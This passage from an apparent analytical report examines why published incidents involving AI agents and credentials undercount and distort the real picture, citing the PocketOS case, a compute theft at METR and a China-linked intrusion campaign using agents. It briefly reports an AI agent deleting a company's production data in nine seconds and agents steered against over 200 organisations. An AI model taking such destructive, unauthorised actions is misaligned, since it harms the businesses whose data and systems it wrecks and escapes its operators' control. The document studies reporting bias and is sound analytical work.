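These cases don't show how often agents lose or misuse credentials, because no register lists every agent that holds credentials and companies choose which failures to publish. The PocketOS case became famous because its founder wrote an angry post that described a nine-second deletion and included a written confession. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same API. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back after a day of wide attention. Publicity may have helped, but a technical difference between the cases could also explain why PocketOS recovered its data.

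Incident collections reflect what the press chooses to cover and repeat its mistakes. The AI Incident Database includes a news article on PocketOS that dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was April 24. The wrong date does little harm, but the database may also omit incidents that customers reported only in a support forum.

Affected organisations also have reasons to delay or soften their accounts of incidents. METR published its account five months after the theft. It first showed the text to several AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their feedback. Few companies would publish as much as METR did, because a business that sells software to banks, for example, has more to lose from such an admission than a non-profit that studies AI risks.

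Thefts that are hard to notice are probably the most under-reported incidents. Copying data is harder to notice than deleting it, because the original stays in place. METR took weeks to notice a thief who was using nearly $29,000 of computing a day, and it might never have noticed one who used $50 a day.

Incident reports also leave out cases where a protection worked, because there is little to report when a broker refuses a hijacked agent's request or a developer undoes a deletion within 48 hours. The reports therefore can't show what share of attacks a broker stops.

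Security companies' reports are also biased, because these companies mainly see their customers' systems and tend to publish cases that their products address. Kaplan, whose employer sells access management, writes that one in eight reported AI breaches now involves an agentic system. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to cause a breach.

The security company CrowdStrike counted the targets of a campaign by a group with links to China. According to Help Net Security, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at important points. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got in and continued their work at nine of these organisations. The true number may be higher, because CrowdStrike could confirm only the intrusions for which it had evidence.
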